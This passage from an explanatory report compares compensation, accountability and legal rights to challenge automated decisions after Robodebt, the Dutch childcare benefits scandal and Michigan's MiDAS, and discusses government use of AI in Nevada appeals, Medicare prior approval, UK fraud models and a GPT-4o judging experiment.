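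In September 2026 parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, under which the payments are tax-free and do not count as income for benefits. Recipients still have to tell Services Australia if the money changes their bank balance.

### What the new documents made it possible to argue

The second settlement is much larger partly because it covers a more serious accusation, misfeasance in public office. Beach sets out what a claimant has to prove:

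1. The official did something beyond their legal power.
2. They did it while purporting to carry out their public duties.
3. They knew it was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and they also intended harm, knew it was likely, or were recklessly indifferent to the risk.
4. It caused the claimant damage.

The third element makes these cases difficult, because an official who was merely careless has not committed misfeasance. The original class action alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but its lawyers did not have the documents that the royal commission later uncovered.

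The new claim alleged misfeasance by five senior officials, including the head of Human Services and its chief lawyer. Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, than for 2015. He saw little difficulty in holding the government liable if the claimants had proved misfeasance. But the government settled, so no court has decided whether any of the officials committed it.

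### Corruption findings without a prosecution

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. The anti-corruption commission initially declined to investigate them and did not start until April 2025. In March 2026 it reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

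It cleared the other four, whom The Point names as Scott Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. Morrison had become prime minister in 2018, while Robodebt was still running. Clearing them of corruption does not contradict the royal commission's criticisms. The commission had found that Morrison failed to ask why the legal advice had changed, and a minister can fail in that duty without being corrupt.

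Withnell and Wilson had already retired, and the anti-corruption commission did not refer them to prosecutors, because it thought the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Their key admissions and statements to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial.

Penny Allman-Payne, a Greens senator, called the outcome "a slap on the wrist" and complained that the scheme's architects had escaped responsibility. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, welcomed the findings but argued that the commission needed reforms, including the power to hold public hearings whenever they would serve the public interest.

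The objection that nobody senior faced consequences is mostly right, but the commission examined only whether six people had acted corruptly in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Its role was not to decide who was to blame for Robodebt as a whole. In a separate inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and Renée Leon, had broken the public service's code of conduct. It could not punish those who had already left.

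### The Dutch €30,000

The Dutch government set up a compensation scheme instead of waiting for a court settlement. It pays at least €30,000 to every parent it recognises as a victim, even those who lost less. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 parents, according to its answers to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). About 60% of recognised parents received exactly €30,000, and the average payment was around €40,400.

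Parents went through a quick test and then a full assessment. The quick test missed 14,805 people whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. The finance ministry told the Dutch parliament that the recovery organisation had assessed nearly all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025.

The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then. Just over €1.7 billion of that was compensation under the standard payment and the full assessments, and the rest included debt relief, payments to children and administration. The government has set aside €11.6 billion in all.

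Parents who lost a home, a business or their health can claim for additional damage. They had made more than 20,000 claims by June 2026, and the Dutch Ministry of Finance expected about 26,000. Under the original procedure, a committee would have needed another 10 to 20 years to work through them. Parents can now go through a foundation called SGH or a government website, both of which use standard amounts for each kind of harm. If those amounts are too low, a parent can ask for an individual calculation, but then has to show that the scandal caused the loss and how large it was. This again puts the burden of proof on people who had lost their benefits over missing paperwork.

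### Why the Dutch payments are taking so long

The recovery organisation regularly misses its legal deadlines. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it had missed that date in 14,083 cases, or 79%. In June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that penalty payments no longer gave it an effective incentive to decide on time. Another 8,703 objections were waiting for a decision at the end of 2025.

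Sandra Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of the operation, is the lawyer who called for compensation in a 2017 memo that the benefits office set aside. In March 2026 the government still thought it could compensate every parent by the end of 2027. By September, SGH was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years, not counting new ones. Four out of five parents choose SGH even though the website is about three times as fast.

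Palmen told parliament again on 12 October that the target was under pressure, in a letter that 1848.nl published as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). Two days later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was likely to miss the target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

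Families whose children were placed in care are also waiting for answers. The government had promised to reassess the files on these placements, but in September 2026 it was not doing so for the time being, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

### Did the Dutch scheme compensate the wrong people?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would be almost half of the total. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises NRC's findings. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. Its sources said that senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings, and that the extra cases had delayed help for the real victims.

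The dispute is partly about old letters from the benefits office, which had stopped some parents' benefits because they had supposedly not replied to its requests. If the office could not show years later that it had written to them, the recovery organisation could treat the lack of proof as evidence that the office had stopped the benefits unfairly. Records of what the office sent might therefore suggest that it had treated some of these parents properly.

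Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent responded. She also said that many parents qualified for several reasons. She refused to reassess everyone because it would be impractical and would frighten families who had been promised certainty. Without a reassessment, nobody can confirm or rule out the figure of 20,000. The government will not ask for the money back.

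### A cabinet resigns

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021, a month after the parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht*. Menno Snel had already stepped down as state secretary in December 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, the former social affairs minister, resigned as Labour Party leader the day before the cabinet fell. But an election was two months away, and the cabinet stayed on as a caretaker. Rutte's party won the election, and he led the next government.

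Prosecutors had decided earlier that January not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The finance ministry had itself reported possible discrimination and *knevelarij*, a form of extortion in which an official demands money knowing it is not owed. Like misfeasance, the offence depends on what the official knew. It would have been hard to prove because the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

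### Michigan and the Bauserman ruling

The federal lawsuit against individual Michigan officials was harder to win because they were personally liable only if they had broken clearly established law. In 2015, Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the state agency itself in state court, arguing that it had violated the Michigan constitution, which forbids the state to take people's property without due process of law. The constitution does not specify whether a person can claim money when that happens.

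In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that MiDAS claimants could seek damages from the state for the alleged violation of their right to fair treatment, according to the State of Michigan. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. The ruling matters beyond MiDAS because a right to fair treatment does little for someone who has already lost their wages if a court cannot order the state to compensate them.

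An earlier ruling in the same case had excluded most of the people accused. Michigan law required people to bring this kind of claim, or give notice of it, within six months of the harm. The claimants sued on 9 September 2015, so in 2019 the court limited the case to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. About 8,100 of some 40,000 people accused were eligible, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023). Someone in Kristen Mendyk's position was too late because the agency first took her money in May 2014, even though it was still taking it in 2016. The cut-off also excluded people who were accused but never had money taken.

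Eligible people had until April 2023 to return two forms. Only about 3,200 joined, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), which reported the court's final approval in January 2024. The settlement therefore averages $6,250 per person before lawyers' fees. Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the claimants, said that they would all receive more than they had lost, and that those who had been through a traumatic event because of the accusation would receive extra. It is unclear why the other 4,900 or so did not join. Some may have been satisfied with an earlier refund, and others may have missed another letter sent to an old address.

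### How the outcomes compare

The table covers compensation, not refunds of money the governments had taken:

| | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from first harm to payment | About 7 for the first settlement, 11 to 13 for the second | Up to 16 for the standard payment, longer for additional damage | About 10 |
| Money per eligible person | $1,000 or $1,750, or more after individual assessment | At least €30,000; average €40,400 | About $6,250 on average, before lawyers' fees |
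| Share of victims covered | About a third registered for the second settlement | Nearly all applicants assessed; 43,753 recognised, possibly including people who were not victims | About 8% of those accused |
| Consequences for officials | Two officials found corrupt, 12 found to have broken the conduct code, no prosecutions | Cabinet resigned, no prosecutions | Federal appeals court ruled for the last two officials in the case |
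| Consequences for contractors | No known penalty | No known penalty | Sued, but no known penalty |

The Dutch payments are the largest, even relative to the original demands. The minimum of €30,000 is about as much as the average family had been told to repay, while Australia's $1,750 is less than half of the average debt there. The Dutch government also accepted a greater risk of paying people who were not victims. Michigan's settlement had the opposite fault. It compensated people well if they qualified, but a date requirement excluded most of those who had been accused.

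Contractors had the largest role in Michigan, where companies had built the system, but the public paid the compensation in all three places. When Beach considered the cost of running the Australian settlement, he pointed out that the money belongs to the public, which includes the victims.

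## What legal rights to challenge an automated decision exist now?

The most specific rights are in the European Union, where people can object to a decision that software made alone and ask how the software reached it. Americans depend mainly on a general constitutional right to a fair procedure. Australians can appeal many automated decisions as they would any other, but as of September 2026 Australia still had not enacted the general law on government automation that the Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023.

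### Europe's right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects, as stopping someone's benefit does, or affects them in a similarly serious way.

Article 22 has exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, or one to which the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. A government can also pass a law that permits automation. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Dutch law, for example, lets agencies automate decisions when a public task requires it, as long as they do not use profiling (automatically evaluating someone's personal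 characteristics).

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored her creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had they ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duties to the woman under Article 22, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

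The same reasoning could cover a benefits official who approves nearly everything the software recommends. It probably would not cover the Dutch childcare benefit model, because officials left the benefit unchanged or increased it in 37% of the applications the model selected, whereas a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost every case.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the software had used their data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to show how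 different data would have changed the result. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An explanation of this kind would have helped people with a Robodebt. In the earlier example of someone who earned $26,000 in half a year, the department could have written that it had spread the money over all 26 fortnights, and that there would be no debt if the job had ended in December. Many people could have spotted that mistake without a lawyer.

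The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and gives them a way to respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an official's signature alone should not be enough to avoid these rules.

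### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates systems as well as individual decisions. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The company that supplies such a system must test it, examine its training data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. The agency that uses it must:

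- assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first using it
- register its use in an EU database
- assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do the job
- tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them or to help make them

Article 86 gives someone harmed by a decision based on such a system the right to have the agency explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if an official made the final decision. But it only entitles people to an explanation, so they still need another law to appeal under.

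The Act may not cover the simplest software. Its definition of AI includes only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and MiDAS ran on fixed rules, so the Act probably would not have covered them. It would have covered the Dutch model, which learned from past cases.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone those duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems that decide on benefits. The Commission argued that companies and agencies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The Act as adopted also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

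The Digital Omnibus would also reword Article 22 of the GDPR, mainly to make it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts. Governments could still pass laws permitting automated decisions on benefits.

### Why the Dutch court struck down SyRI

The claimants in the SyRI case challenged the whole system, and nobody had to prove that the software had wrongly flagged them. Civil rights groups brought the case, and FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

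The Hague District Court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology to do it. But it held that a government adopting such technology has a special responsibility to balance the technology's advantages against the intrusion into private life.

SyRI failed that test mainly because of its secrecy. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use the information to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check how the software worked or whether it treated people in poor neighbourhoods as suspicious because of their income or background. Neither could the people whose records it used, and the law did not require the government to tell people when it had reported them as a risk.

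The court also objected to how much data SyRI could use. The 17 categories were so broad that it was hard to think of personal information they excluded, and no independent body had to approve a project in advance. The judges did not decide whether SyRI's reports were automated decisions under Article 22, because they had already found that the legislation violated Article 8.

The ruling removed the legal basis for SyRI, and the government did not appeal. But a district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one concerned only the SyRI legislation, so it did not prevent agencies from using risk models under other laws.

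### The American test for a fair procedure

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit to which someone is legally entitled as property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedure is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The court weighed three things:

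1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help
3. what that safeguard would cost the government in money and effort

Eldridge lost because the judges thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money the government owed him. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before the government ended someone's welfare payments, because a person who relies on welfare may have nothing else to live on. Under *Goldberg*, some claimants therefore keep their payments until they have had a hearing, which is a form of suspensive effect, while under *Eldridge* others must manage without the money until they win.

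Rough figures show how the test might apply to MiDAS. In the earlier example, the Michigan agency demanded $9,050 from someone who owed nothing. If getting weekly wage records cost $100 per case and prevented such a demand in one case out of ten, the safeguard would save claimants an average of $905 per case, about nine times what it cost the state. Judges don't literally do this arithmetic, but figures like these would strongly favour requiring the check.

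The test has a weakness when an agency processes cases on a large scale, because courts look at the risk of error in cases generally. An agency could therefore defend a system that is usually right even if it seriously harms an unusual minority. But a faulty formula can still violate due process. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho found that the state's software for setting disability care budgets was so unreliable that it did so.

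Federal agencies also have rules specifically about AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems, assess their effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer human review and a chance to appeal. But officials can waive these requirements, and a claimant generally cannot sue to enforce a memorandum. M-25-21 does not govern a state's own use of AI, so it would not have applied to MiDAS.

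### Australia's missing framework

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions, and also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for them. The government accepted both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework in late 2024, but the government had published no proposals by the end of May 2026, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026).

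Meanwhile, parliament had been authorising automation one law at a time. By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, and many had no safeguards.

In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for automated decision-making, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework was meant to recognise the importance of "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions. The government promised to write rules but gave people no new right to use against an agency.

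On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill of her own. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes three requirements for all federal agencies:

- disclose where they use automated decisions
- provide human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions
- give people a fast and genuine right to review

The bill would also put both of the royal commission's recommendations into law, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The article says the government had not committed to introducing safeguards, which overlooks the July promise. But Chaney was right that no framework was in place. She noted that the government agreed to a limited override for the aged care algorithm only after months of complaints and a Senate revolt. She added that this did not help people dealing with other agencies.

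Chaney cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but they were people in her electorate who took part in her consultation, so they may not represent Australians in general. A more serious obstacle is that a private member's bill rarely becomes law without the government's support.

### Automating discretion in disability insurance

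Less than three weeks before Chaney introduced her bill, Australia passed a law that went in the other direction. It changed the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government proposed the large package of changes in 2026, mostly to slow the growth in the scheme's costs and reduce fraud. Parliament passed it on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026).

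The package lets software make decisions that require discretion, an evaluative judgment or a "state of mind", such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains the process:

1. The chief executive of the agency that runs the NDIS authorises a program, in writing, to act under a particular section of the law. At first this covers only four sections, mostly about paying claims.
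2. The responsible minister can add other sections, though either house of parliament can reject the addition. If a section involves judgment, the minister has to be satisfied that automating it is appropriate.
3. For any decision involving judgment, the chief executive publishes a set of rules at least seven days before adopting them. The rules list particular circumstances and the result that must always follow from each.
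4. The software decides the cases that match a listed circumstance and sends the rest to a person.

For example, the software could approve cheap equipment if it appears on a list and fits the person's existing plan. The government argues that this doesn't automate discretion, because a program may decide only when the relevant facts are objective. Automation is also hard to avoid for payments, since the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day.

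Brennan and colleagues believe that no previous Australian law had explicitly allowed software to make discretionary decisions. They object that the minister could eventually extend automation to almost anything the agency does, and they want parliament to approve each extension by statute. They would let software make discretionary decisions only when this clearly benefits the person.

The requirement that facts be objective gives less protection than it appears to. MiDAS, for instance, found fraud when no form had arrived, and a computer can objectively establish that a form is missing. The new law also requires the chief executive to be satisfied that the rules match how a person could lawfully decide, but this safeguard depends on the executive's judgment, and Robodebt's managers maintained that averaging was lawful.

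Any decision notice required by law must state that a computer made the decision. The chief executive must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the software makes only decisions a person could validly have made. But breaking either duty does not in itself make a decision invalid. The justification given in the Parliament of Australia memorandum is that doubts about thousands of decisions a day could disrupt payments. People can still ask a court to rule a decision unlawful on other grounds.

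The chief executive can replace a computer's decision with a better one but cannot delegate this power. If just one claim in a thousand went wrong, one person could have 660 decisions to correct each day. Many claimants could use another route, such as resubmitting the claim or requesting an internal review. But Brennan and colleagues point out that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request, and that ordinary staff may see mistakes they cannot correct.

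The Senate made its last changes on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no change to the automation provisions, but it describes protections that people with a Robodebt lacked. The agency must tell a participant that it believes a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then explain any decision to recover the money. People who did not keep a record in the required form can offer other evidence that they received the service.

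Another part of the package still allows the agency to suspend a person's plan if they have not answered requests for information and it has made reasonable attempts to contact them. It can revoke the plan if there is no contact within 90 days. For a person in hospital or without a stable address, the outcome depends largely on what the agency considers a reasonable attempt.

### Can the tribunal still change the result?

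People can still seek merits review under the automation provisions, because the law treats a computer's decision as the chief executive's own. They can appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal whenever they could have appealed against the same decision by an official. Brennan and colleagues worried that internal reviews might be blocked, because the chief executive normally cannot review their own decisions. The revised memorandum describes an exception that allows internal review of computer decisions.

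A separate change in how the agency sets people's budgets is the greater threat to merits review. Officials now decide which supports are reasonable and necessary. Under the new system, an assessor will interview the person using a standard questionnaire, and the agency will use a fixed method to turn the results into a budget. Adults will start moving to this system in April 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026).

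The government says that appeal rights will stay the same. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) says the tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the agency applied the budget method correctly. But nobody can appeal against the assessment on its own. If the tribunal thinks the assessment is wrong, it can arrange a replacement for all or part of it.

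Agency managers told staff that the tribunal would no longer be able to change a plan or restore funding and could only send the plan back for another assessment, according to a Guardian Australia report that a senator tabled in parliament. In December 2025, executives confirmed to a Senate committee that most participants would be unable to appeal to an outside body about their total funding (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). A health department official told the senators that parliament had passed the legislation allowing this the year before, according to CathNews. The August 2026 package therefore did not introduce this change.

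Suppose a woman is assessed as needing 20 hours of help a week, but the tribunal decides, after hearing evidence from her doctor, that she needs 30. In a full merits review, the tribunal could give her a budget for 30 hours. If it can only order another assessment, the result might be 30 hours, 20 again, or even 15. The department warns in its fact sheet that a new assessment can reduce a person's assessed needs.

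Both accounts could be technically correct. A tribunal conducting a merits review generally has the same powers as the official whose decision it reviews. If the law requires that official to apply a formula to an assessment, the tribunal must apply it too. A government can therefore weaken an appeal by removing the official's discretion, without changing the tribunal itself.

The tribunal therefore keeps merits review of the plan and should be able to correct a mistake in applying the formula. Its power over how much help someone needs seems closer to sending the decision back to be made again. The final position depends on rules that the government was still drafting in August 2026, when it asked the public which circumstances should lead to a replacement assessment. Software is not yet allowed to set the new budgets alone, but the minister could add them to the decisions it may make.

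### Would these rights have stopped the three scandals?

Robodebt was already unlawful, and the department kept averaging people's incomes after losing hundreds of appeals. It might have broken another statute too, unless that statute made the method public or gave somebody the power to stop the averaging.

The table applies each right to all three places as if it had existed there at the time. Some of these rights did exist in one of the places. A 1995 EU directive contained an earlier version of Article 22, and the US Constitution already bound Michigan.

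| Right | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of automated decisions (GDPR Article 22, UK 2025 Act) | Applies to debts the software raised alone. Limited help, because staff also used averaging. | Mostly does not apply, because officials made the most harmful decisions. | Applies. Helps people who learn of the accusation in time. |
| Explanation of an automated decision (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) | Applies. Could have exposed the averaging to many people. | Mostly does not apply, for the same reason. | Applies. No help if the letter goes to an old address. |
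| EU AI Act | Probably does not apply to fixed rules. | Applies to the risk model. Might have removed the citizenship indicator, but not the all-or-nothing rule. | Probably does not apply to fixed rules. |
| Human rights challenge to a whole system (SyRI) | Applies. An early case by an organisation might have stopped it. | Applies to the secret model and blacklist, but less clearly to the repayment rule. | Applies. An early case might have stopped it. |
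| US due process | Applies. Strong case against demanding money without evidence. | Applies. Strong case against stopping payments before investigating the family. | Did apply. Claimants sued in 2015, well after the harm began. |
| US federal memorandum on AI | Doubtful for simple arithmetic. | Applies to the risk model only. | Does not apply to a state agency. |
| Merits review | Did apply. Corrected individual debts but did not stop the scheme. | Little help while the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing rule. | Judges could already replace findings. This did not change the software. |
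| Remittal only | The department could average the income again. | The office could apply the same strict rule again. | The agency could run the same decision tree again. |
| NDIS automation rules of 2026 | Apply. Publishing the rule might have exposed averaging early. | Apply to little of the harm. | Apply. "No reply" is objective, so the worst rule might have survived. |
| Chaney's bill | Would probably apply. Helps if officials are free to reject averaging. | Would apply to the model, but not to officials' own decisions. | Would probably apply. Helps if officials are free to reject a fraud finding. |

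## What changes when an advanced AI model makes the judgment?

An advanced AI model can make judgments that governments used to leave to people, such as whether to believe a claimant's explanation. It could avoid many of the crude errors that Robodebt and MiDAS made. But governments can use it to automate more kinds of decisions, including rulings on appeals. Its mistakes may also be harder to find and prove.

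Robodebt's false debts came from a division that anyone who knew about it could check by hand. Current language models can read a scanned payslip, a doctor's letter or a hearing transcript, compare it with the law, and write a decision with reasons. Nevada officials expect their tool to produce a ruling on an unemployment appeal in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

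The three scandals show what can happen when an agency makes decisions cheaply and leaves people to prove them wrong. None of them involved a language model, so any claim about how one would treat claimants is an extrapolation from a few early government uses and from experiments. Most of those experiments used models that companies have since replaced with much better ones.

### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal rulings

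When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Under the new process, a tool built on Google's AI reads the evidence and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool looks up state unemployment law and past appeals in a database, so it doesn't depend only on what the model learned in training.

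Nevada's employment department (DETR) called the tool's first results "transformational" in a 2025 award entry, *Transforming Public Service*, and claimed to have cut the time for a decision by up to 75%. But in March 2026 it was still testing the tool on old appeals. Its director, Christopher Sewell, acknowledged that the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked documents, but said the department had fixed both problems. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent that spring, described the tool as already in use.

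The tool takes five minutes, and the referee's check adds another 10 to 30. A simple appeal that used to take 10 minutes would therefore take longer, while one that used to take three hours might take half an hour. Most of the time saved is on the hardest cases, where a draft is most likely to have missed something.

Nevada's contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At that rate, 10,000 draft decisions would include 1,000 that staff considered wrong. If referees caught 70% of those, 300 people would still get a wrong ruling. Sewell wants higher accuracy than the contract requires.

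Nevada has brought AI into the hearing stage. The state doesn't need claimants' consent to use it, and they cannot opt out. They can challenge the referee's ruling before a state review board and then in court, but the court "cannot substitute its own judgment" for the referee's, according to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). The hearing is therefore a claimant's main chance to establish the facts. In Michigan, judges at hearings threw out most of the fraud findings that reached them.

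### AI review of treatment requests in Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states on 1 January 2026. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies review the requests with AI and earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

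A clinician must review every refusal, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the procedure and submitted a claim. A patient who wants to appeal must therefore first find a doctor willing to perform the procedure without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

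The companies lose their payment for a refusal if an appeal overturns it. Late or inaccurate decisions also reduce their pay, but only by 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency. A company that lost 10% of its rate but refused 20% more requests would earn 8% more (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), provided the extra refusals weren't overturned. The agency can also withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot.

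The same records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies were supposed to respond within three days. Hanson reports that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters by late February. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that once took about two weeks to complete.

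Most of these failures involved late letters and unfinished software, which were familiar problems in Michigan. One company, Innovaccer, planned to approve every request automatically until its system was ready. These failures reveal little about the AI's judgment. The published records don't show how often the AI was wrong about a patient's needs, and the agency's letters to the companies don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

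Officials argue that advance approval reduces fraud and contains costs, while doctors and patients have called the pilot "horrendous", as Tahir reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the pilot substantially affects patients' and doctors' rights and that the agency running it should have submitted it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal of the pilot. It was still running in November, under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December.

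### Fraud and debt models in Britain and Australia

Benefit agencies more often use AI to choose which cases staff should examine. In the UK, applicants for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance on their first payment. A machine learning model picks out requests that look fraudulent and sends them to an official, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Applicants can appeal against the official's decision in the usual way or ask for the advance again, but they have no separate way to challenge the model.

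The officials also receive randomly chosen requests, and the department does not tell them which ones the model selected. This avoids a weakness of the Dutch system, where officials knew that the model had rated an application as risky. The British model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk. Even so, if 5% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 15% of those the model selected would be, and the other 85% would come from honest people. Their median wait is one day longer than the wait for requests that software approves.

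The department's own analysis found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. In October 2026 an opposition MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The government replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The reply may be accurate, because the advances model refers requests to an official for review, but it gave the MP no information about that model. A month later the department was testing another model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).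 The department said staff would make all the decisions.

Australia has been more cautious since Robodebt. Services Australia, the benefits agency, does not use AI to process claims, and people make the final decisions, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* reports that in 2025 the agency tested a model that searched a backlog of potential debts for cases where the person probably owed nothing. Because these cases were easy to resolve, the agency gave them to junior staff. A welfare advocate welcomed the fact that people made the decisions but asked which characteristics the model was using.

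### Judgments that fixed rules could not make

MiDAS could not read an explanation, so when claimants chose "Other" on Michigan's questionnaire, their cases left the automatic process and went to a person. A language model could read what they wrote, look at their payslips and decide whether they had meant to deceive. That would help people with a good explanation, but the agency would no longer need to send such cases to a person.

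Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested how a model handles a judgment of this kind in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which outcome precedent favoured. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had been swayed by sympathy.

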